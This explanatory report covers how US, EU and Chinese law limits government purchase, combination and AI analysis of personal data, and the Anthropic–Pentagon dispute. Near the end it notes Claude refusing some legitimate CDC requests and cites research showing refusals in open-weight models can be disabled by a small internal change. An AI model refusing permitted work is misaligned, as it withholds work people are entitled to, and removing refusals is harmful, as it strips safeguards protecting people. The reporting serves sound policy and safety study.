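The Chatrie opinion can be quoted on both sides of the dispute over whether agencies need a warrant to buy data. It describes an intrusion that occurs when police "demand the information", which helps the agencies because a purchase is not a demand. But it also rejects the idea that data from ordinary phone use "can be freely passed on to the government". *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes Alito's warning that police will need a warrant whenever they "access any cell-phone location information from a third party". Taken literally,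 that would include purchases, but Alito was dissenting, and dissenting judges often describe a ruling they oppose as broadly as they can.

The critics' reading seems to fit the Court's reasoning better, since that reasoning depends on how revealing the data is and whether people really chose to share it, and buying the data changes neither. But a court can rule on this only if someone brings a case, and people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data.

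Congress could settle the question by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 to 199, but the Senate never took it up, and similar bills are still pending. Requiring a warrant would limit how much data agencies could get, because a warrant has to describe what police will search and why, and no judge could approve one for the movements of everyone in a state.

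Some states have gone further. In 2025, Montana barred its own agencies from buying such data, and Maryland and Oregon forbid companies to sell people's precise locations. California lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days. They must then match each request to their files, so a broker that has Joan only under an advertising identifier may miss her unless she supplies that identifier. California's law also exempts public records, including the property records that could help identify her phone.

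A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 bars brokers from selling precise location data on more than 1,000 American devices a year to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to companies tied to them, even if the data contains no names. Brokers who sell to other foreign buyers must make them promise not to resell the data to those countries, though buyers could break that promise. American agencies may still buy the same data.

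Intelligence agencies have their own rules, set out in the 2024 framework for commercially available information. Data counts as sensitive if it includes a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying details, or more than a minimal volume of information about activities that reveal their pattern of life. But according to Just Security, each agency decides what "substantial" means and which safeguards to apply. The framework does not list location tracking as a sensitive category. It suggests deleting Americans' details as a safeguard, but doesn't mention LLMs, which can weaken that safeguard by inferring what an agency has removed. The framework doesn't cover ICE or local police.

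### Combination

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 out of concern about government computers. It forbids federal agencies from sharing a citizen's or permanent resident's records without consent, with some exceptions. The widest exception is for a "routine use", which an agency can create by publishing a notice, as long as the use is compatible with the purpose for which the government collected the record. Other statutes can also authorize sharing, as the judge in the Medicaid case found they did for basic details about people in the country illegally.

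A 1988 amendment on computer matching requires agencies to sign a written agreement before comparing files to find, say, people wrongly receiving benefits. Before cutting off someone's payments, they must normally check the match independently and give the person a chance to contest it. These are sensible protections against a false link between two people named Joan Cook. But they mainly cover benefits and federal payrolls, with exemptions for counterintelligence and for many police investigations of named people. An officer who joins purchased phone data to a property file is unlikely to need an agreement.

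### Analysis

The most heated American debate about analysis is over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. When a target writes to an American, the American's side of the conversation can end up in the database, and officials can then search the database for that American without a judge's approval.

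Critics want a warrant for that second step, because the target is now an American. Intelligence officials reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully and that requiring a warrant would endanger national security. According to EIN Presswire's *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed*, the House rejected a warrant amendment in 2024 in a 212–212 tie. Officials had improperly searched for protesters, journalists and 19,000 political donors, and the FBI made another estimated 4,000 improper searches after it tightened its internal rules.

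Section 702 expired in June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. On April 29 the House passed a bill that would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for information about Americans and set prison terms for deliberate misuse, but it did not require a warrant. The bill also included an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. On June 5 the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. Six days later the House failed to pass a short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported.

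Congress had still not renewed Section 702 in late November, but surveillance under it continued because existing court orders allow it until March 17, 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that month that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, though he feared that companies might stop complying, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

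Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants the program renewed before his own party takes control of Congress in January. He says he has seen "zero evidence of abuse" and expects the new Congress to pass a very different law. That is why advocacy groups want to wait. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter in which 27 groups oppose any attempt to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports their argument that AI has made reform more urgent by making it cheaper to analyze Americans' data.

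The reach of a warrant rule would also depend on what counts as a search of the database. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes a secret ruling in which the surveillance court criticized agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The FBI's director has said that more than 99 percent of the bureau's searches follow the rules. If that figure leaves out unlogged searches, the true compliance rate is unknown.

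An LLM could make the problem worse. An analyst might ask which people in the database are planning to protest a trade deal. To answer, the model might read thousands of Americans' messages, even though the analyst never typed an American's name. A rule written for searches by name may not cover this kind of request.

President Trump's national security memorandum on AI, issued on June 5, 2026, replaced a 2024 memorandum that set out safeguards but let agencies decide when to apply them. According to Just Security, the new memorandum requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law but gives no details. That requirement adds no limits where existing law has no rule about an AI's inferences. A framework of safeguards was due in September 2026, but there seems to be no public version.

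### Use

American law becomes stricter again when the government acts against someone. Police need probable cause to make an arrest, and the First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for lawful protest. It also limits the government's power to demand lists of a group's supporters. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the civil rights group to reveal its members. But an agency that buys location data could compile much of such a list itself by checking whose phones were at the group's meetings.

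The Privacy Act forbids federal agencies to keep a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person expressly authorizes it, or the record is relevant to an authorized law enforcement activity. Police agencies can exempt their files from much of the Act, but not from this rule. In 2019 a federal appeals court ordered the FBI to delete a memo about the website Antiwar.com because the memo was no longer relevant to any authorized law enforcement activity.

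To sue over a file kept on them, people still have to find out about it and show that it harmed them. In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that opponents of the Vietnam War could not challenge the Army's program of keeping files on civilians merely because the program's existence discouraged them from speaking.

### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether someone buys data or demands it. Anyone who handles personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent, and a specific purpose. They may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. An app that collects Joan's location for a weather forecast therefore can't simply pass it to a broker who sells it to the police. Joan's advertising identifier counts as personal data even without her name.

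The GDPR gives extra protection to data about political opinions, health and religion, and in 2022 the EU's top court held that this includes facts that can be inferred from other data. The GDPR also restricts profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. People generally have the right not to face a significant decision made entirely by a machine. In 2023 the court applied this right to a credit score calculated by a separate company, because the lender relied heavily on the score. A decision can therefore be covered even if a person formally approves it.

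These rules protect people less in practice than their text suggests. In 2024 an American data broker gave German journalists a free sample of 3.6 billion phone locations recorded in Germany. Regulators can also fine a foreign company more easily than they can collect the money. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million that year, and Clearview replied that the GDPR did not apply to it.

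The EU's AI Act adds bans that have been in force since February 2025. Nobody may use AI to build a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, which describes Clearview's method well. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but they may use it to support a human judgment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A search for people who resemble past attackers would probably be illegal, while a search for associates of a known suspect might not be.

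A separate directive sets similar but looser rules for police. National security is mostly outside EU law, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. An intelligence service must still obey its own country's law and the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court has required safeguards for bulk interception. EU law can also apply to the company that supplies the data. In 2020, the EU's top court ruled that it applies when a government orders phone companies to keep or hand over records for national security.

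### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, resembles the GDPR. It requires a specific purpose and usually consent for processing personal data, and it gives extra protection to location data. The government enforces it against companies, and in 2022 it fined the ride-hailing firm Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking this and other data laws.

The law also covers government agencies, but they need no consent to carry out their legal duties. They don't have to notify people when secrecy laws apply or when notice would interfere with those duties. Cameras in public places are legal if public security requires them. Other laws define police duties broadly, and no independent court is likely to narrow them, so police could run a system like the one in Xinjiang even under a law that looks strict.

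### Who attended the protest?

Suppose Joan joins a protest outside the town hall. An agency buys a month of location data for the area and asks an AI model who was at the protest. The model traces each phone that was there to its owner's home, then uses the address to find the owner's name.

| Step | US federal agency | Police in an EU country | EU intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app collects Joan's location | Legal unless the app deceived her | Legal with valid consent | Legal with valid consent |
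| A broker sells it to the agency | Legal on the agencies' reading, unless state law bans the sale | Almost certainly illegal for the broker | Almost certainly illegal for the broker |
| The agency links the phone to her name | Usually legal | Only if necessary for a lawful police purpose | Depends on national law |
| The AI lists the protesters | No specific ban | Only if strictly necessary, because the list reveals political opinions | Depends on national law |
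| The agency keeps or uses the list | Illegal to keep without statutory authority or a law enforcement reason; illegal to punish lawful protest | Same strict test | National law and the human rights convention |

In the United States, the first clear federal legal barrier comes after the AI has answered. Even then, the agency could claim that it was investigating a threat, and Joan would probably never learn that her name was on the list. If the agency had instead ordered an app company to hand over data on the phones outside the town hall, it would normally have needed a warrant. The Supreme Court mentioned protest marches and political rallies as events that police could use such data to examine. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would create a barrier earlier, when the agency buys the data.

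European law should stop the sale, but the journalists' free sample shows that brokers do not always obey it. European police would face a second legal obstacle in asking the AI for names, although they might argue that Joan made her opinion public by protesting in the street. The AI Act would probably not stop them from asking, because the model is neither predicting a crime nor recognizing faces.

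A government can also change the law to allow the searches it wants. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition to identify people at banned events, after ruling-party politicians had promised to stop Budapest's Pride march. The AI Act restricts live face recognition in public more tightly than later searches of recorded video, so police would have faced weaker limits if they had waited until after the march to search the footage.

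## What safeguards can data holders and AI developers apply?

Organizations that hold personal data can give people some protection that does not depend on the law, because a legal change cannot bring back data that nobody kept. Companies that build AI models can add more. But most of these safeguards can be switched off, so it matters who can do that as well as what each safeguard prevents.

### Collecting less and deleting sooner

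In 2016 a US grand jury demanded records on two phone numbers from the company behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One number had no account. For the other, the company could hand over only the time the user had joined and the date of the last connection, because it kept nothing else.

Data that an organization keeps can outlast the officials who promised to use it well. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers listed each resident's religion, and the German occupiers later used them to find Jews. Resistance members blew up the Amsterdam registry in March 1943 but destroyed only about 15 percent of its cards.

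An organization can often collect less data and still do its job. Joan's weather app could forecast rain from coordinates rounded to a tenth of a degree, about 11 kilometers north to south. Since 2020, iPhone owners have been able to give an app only their approximate location. With that setting, the app never receives data showing which wing of the hospital Joan was in, and neither its developer nor a broker can turn precise location back on.

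Flock's plan to keep sightings for seven days instead of 30 would cut its record of the Norfolk driver from about 130 sightings to about 30, which is still enough to suggest where he lives and works. But Joan's car passes the hospital every third Tuesday, so a seven-day record would contain at most one of those trips, too few to show a pattern. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless the plate is on a wanted list. Police there can still stop a stolen car as it passes, but they can't look up where a murder suspect drove last week.

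A company that shortens a deletion period can later lengthen it, and a court can suspend deletion. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order lasted until September. Deleting one copy of a file also leaves any others in place, and ICE could not be sure of finding every version of the Medicaid file.

### Keeping databases apart

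Austria gives each resident a different number for each area of government, such as tax or health. Software combines the resident's secret base number with a code for the area, then scrambles the result in a way that is impractical to reverse. A tax official who obtains a health file finds no number in it that matches his own records. In Xinjiang, by contrast, a single identity number links all of a person's records.

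Giving each person a different ID number in each file prevents the easiest ways of linking records, but the files may still contain names and birth dates, and LLMs can match people using less information than that. A government can also order its agencies to connect their files, as Trump did in 2025.

An agency can answer individual queries instead of sharing whole files. If ICE had only been able to submit one name at a time and receive an address, it would have had no Medicaid file to lose. A daily limit on lookups would make copying the records even harder. At 50 lookups a day, one officer would need more than 4,000 years to copy the records of all 77 million enrollees. The limit would not stop an officer from misusing a single lookup, for example to find his former wife.

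The case of the school in Minab is an argument against keeping agencies' records separate. But the record missing from the target database described a building, and agencies can connect their records of schools without connecting their records of pupils.

### Reasons, logs and outside reviewers

Many police databases ask officers to give a reason for each search. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that an officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but documents released later described a death investigation. The public learned of the search only because outsiders had obtained the logs. Officers who know about the scandal may now enter vaguer reasons.

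A reviewer needs to see the case file behind each search as well as the search log. If 5 percent of all searches are improper, a random sample of 100 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 is improper, the chance is about 10 percent. Random checks can therefore reveal widespread misuse in a department, but they will usually miss a single stalker. A complaint from the victim would help more, if she could find out that somebody had searched for her.

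Reviewers inside an agency depend on it for their jobs, and the agency's administrators may be able to edit the log. Immediately sending a copy of each entry to an outside body makes tampering harder. But an outside body can lose its power. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programs, and left it without a quorum.

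### Adding noise to statistics

Suppose Joan's hospital publishes the number of chemotherapy patients in each ZIP code. A neighbor who knows of 40 patients in Joan's ZIP code sees the figure 41 and suspects that Joan is the other one. If he knows that everyone else is healthy, he can be certain.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. A procedure M that includes some randomness is differentially private if

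Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two files D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. The data holder chooses ε (epsilon). When it is close to zero, every result is almost as likely without Joan's record as with it.

The hospital can achieve this by adding a random number, usually small, to each count. With ε = 0.5, the published figure would be wrong by two patients on average. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, a neighbor who started with even odds that Joan was a patient could end up at most 62 percent sure. This limit holds whatever else he knows and however capable his AI model is.

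The losses add up, however. Ten such figures that each include Joan have a combined ε of 5, which would allow the neighbor to become more than 99 percent sure. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting tables, under a slightly looser version of the definition. At that value the formal limit alone guarantees little privacy, but a smaller ε would have made the figures for small towns less accurate.

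Differential privacy cannot protect a file whose purpose is looking up named people, because it limits how much any answer can depend on one person's record. If a detective asks whether Joan's phone was at the hospital on Tuesday, the answer he wants depends entirely on hers. With ε = 0.5, a system that was equally reliable for yes and no answers could be right at most 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The hospital also still has the original file, so an official who wants Joan's diagnosis can demand that instead of the statistics.

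### Rewriting text

Removing names from a document leaves clues that an LLM can use, such as the mention of a hook turn that revealed a commuter was in Melbourne. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal information failed to protect 74 percent of the information in a set of medical exam questions, many of which describe a patient.

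An LLM can also find and remove such clues. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab and colleagues had one model guess facts about the writer and explain which words revealed them. Another model then rewrote those words, and the cycle repeated. If Joan mentioned a closed bridge, the rewritten post might mention only a longer drive. The rewritten text revealed less about the writer than text from commercial anonymization tools did, and it kept more of the original meaning.

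Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) presented *IncogniText*, which rewrites a post to suggest false private attributes for the writer. They reported that this cut correct guesses about those attributes by more than 90 percent. This method might suit a gardening forum, but a false hint in a medical record or a research interview could mislead the people who rely on it.

These tests mostly measure whether a model can guess an attribute such as age or location, but an attacker with web access may be able to identify a person from a combination of details that the rewriting left in. The tests also use current models, but a hospital cannot withdraw a text that strangers have already copied, so the rewriting has to withstand future models too.

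### What an AI developer can control

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, which includes refusing some requests. Separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that lists forbidden uses.

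Refusals prevent some misuse by people who have no other model to use, but they can fail when a harmful task looks like a series of harmless parts. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to arrange an exception. It is hard to decide which requests for personal data to refuse, because a journalist checking a source and a stalker may ask the same question. Claude 4.5 rarely refused when Ko and colleagues asked it directly to find the person who appeared in two tables.

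Monitoring an account can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. Anthropic and OpenAI found many of the criminals and government users they banned this way. But monitoring requires the developer to examine customers' conversations, which often contain personal data too, and it works only where the developer can see those conversations. The Pentagon used a special version of Claude called Claude Gov, whose monitoring software gave each request a risk score but could not intervene. Anthropic could not see the scores or the requests.

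On those systems, Anthropic could therefore rely only on the customer's promise to obey its ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The company could not detect a violation, change the model, or shut it down once it was in use.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

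In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24 he called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept.

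In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline. He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life.

On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a vendor from sensitive systems for fear of sabotage or spying. The formal letter arrived on March 4. That morning, the official who had written its justification emailed Amodei a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

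Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In April, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to run AI on its classified networks. Just Security names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

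The courts then reached opposite results. On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

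The majority was concerned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might add others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use, but the judges thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. The evidence in California makes that risk look small, since an update means replacing the whole model and the Pentagon tests each new one first. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

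On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

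### Who should set the limit?

The Pentagon argues that the ban was unnecessary. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Hegseth added that a vendor should not have "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

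If existing law forbids everything in Anthropic's clause, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting it. But the parties might disagree about what the clause covers, and a commander cannot wait for a company's lawyers. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had expected a real-time phone call before it would allow an exception. The California court found no evidence that the company wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

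The more important disagreement is over what counts as surveillance. Just Security points out that the Pentagon's assurance doesn't cover data it buys. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. On the Pentagon's reading, asking an LLM to find patterns in such data would be a lawful use, even if the data covered millions of Americans. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but when Axios reported on the deal, the terms did not explicitly rule out using purchased records.

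Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, argues in Justia Verdict that mass surveillance may already be unconstitutional but that Anthropic still had good reasons to want the ban in writing. A contract can settle a question that courts have not answered, but it is a weak way to settle it for the whole country because the next vendor can agree to different terms. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should write these rules. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from a digital rights group that supported the company in court, blames Congress for leaving people's privacy to closed-door negotiations.

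### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had more control over its customer, because Unit 8200 kept its recordings of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers. The company's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, but a review it announced in May 2025 found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken them. That August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on leaked documents and interviews. Microsoft opened another review and in September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

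Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records during the review and had not looked at the customer's files. That protects the privacy of ordinary customers, but the company may then learn of a violation only from a journalist or an employee. The publicity also gave the unit time to move its data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data center within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's servers instead.

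Microsoft's decision probably disrupted the unit's work, and it showed other customers that the company would sometimes enforce its terms, but the decision did not delete the recordings.

### A government, an insider and an open-weight model

| Safeguard | Determined government | Insider | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not collecting data | Works unless the government orders collection | Works | Works |
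| Deleting data | Works for data already gone | Works unless the insider has a copy | Works unless a copy survives |
| Separate databases | Fails if the government orders a merger | Limits what one person can reach | Makes matching harder |
| Lookup limits and outside review | Fail if the government controls the reviewers | Deter misuse and prevent bulk copying | No effect on data already copied |
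| Differential privacy | Protects the statistics, not the original file | Protects the statistics, not the original file | Works on the statistics |
| Rewritten text | Protects the published version only | Protects the published version only | Weakens as models improve |
| Refusals and account monitoring | Fail if the government changes vendor | May stop or expose an insider who uses the service | Mostly fail |
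| Contract terms | Depend on the government's honesty | May justify dismissal afterward | Hard to enforce |

Encryption can prevent a company from reading the data it stores, but a government can press the company to stop offering such encryption. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for online backups from new users in Britain, reportedly after the government secretly ordered it to provide access. Apple removed the feature openly instead of weakening it in secret, so people knew it was no longer available.

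Insiders are easier to restrain because they have to use systems that someone else controls. The best combination is probably a limit on lookups, a second person's approval for sensitive searches, and a log that the insider cannot edit. An administrator who can change all three still poses the danger they are meant to prevent, so no one person should control all of them.

AI developers have almost no control over open-weight models after releasing them. They cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and there are no user accounts to ban. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed on 13 such models that a small change to a model's internal calculations could disable most refusals with little effect on its other abilities.

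Protection then depends on what data the model's user can get. If Joan's phone sent only her approximate location, no model can use that to work out which hospital wing she visited. But her five years of posts as mossyboots are already public, and deleting them now would not remove the copies other people have saved.
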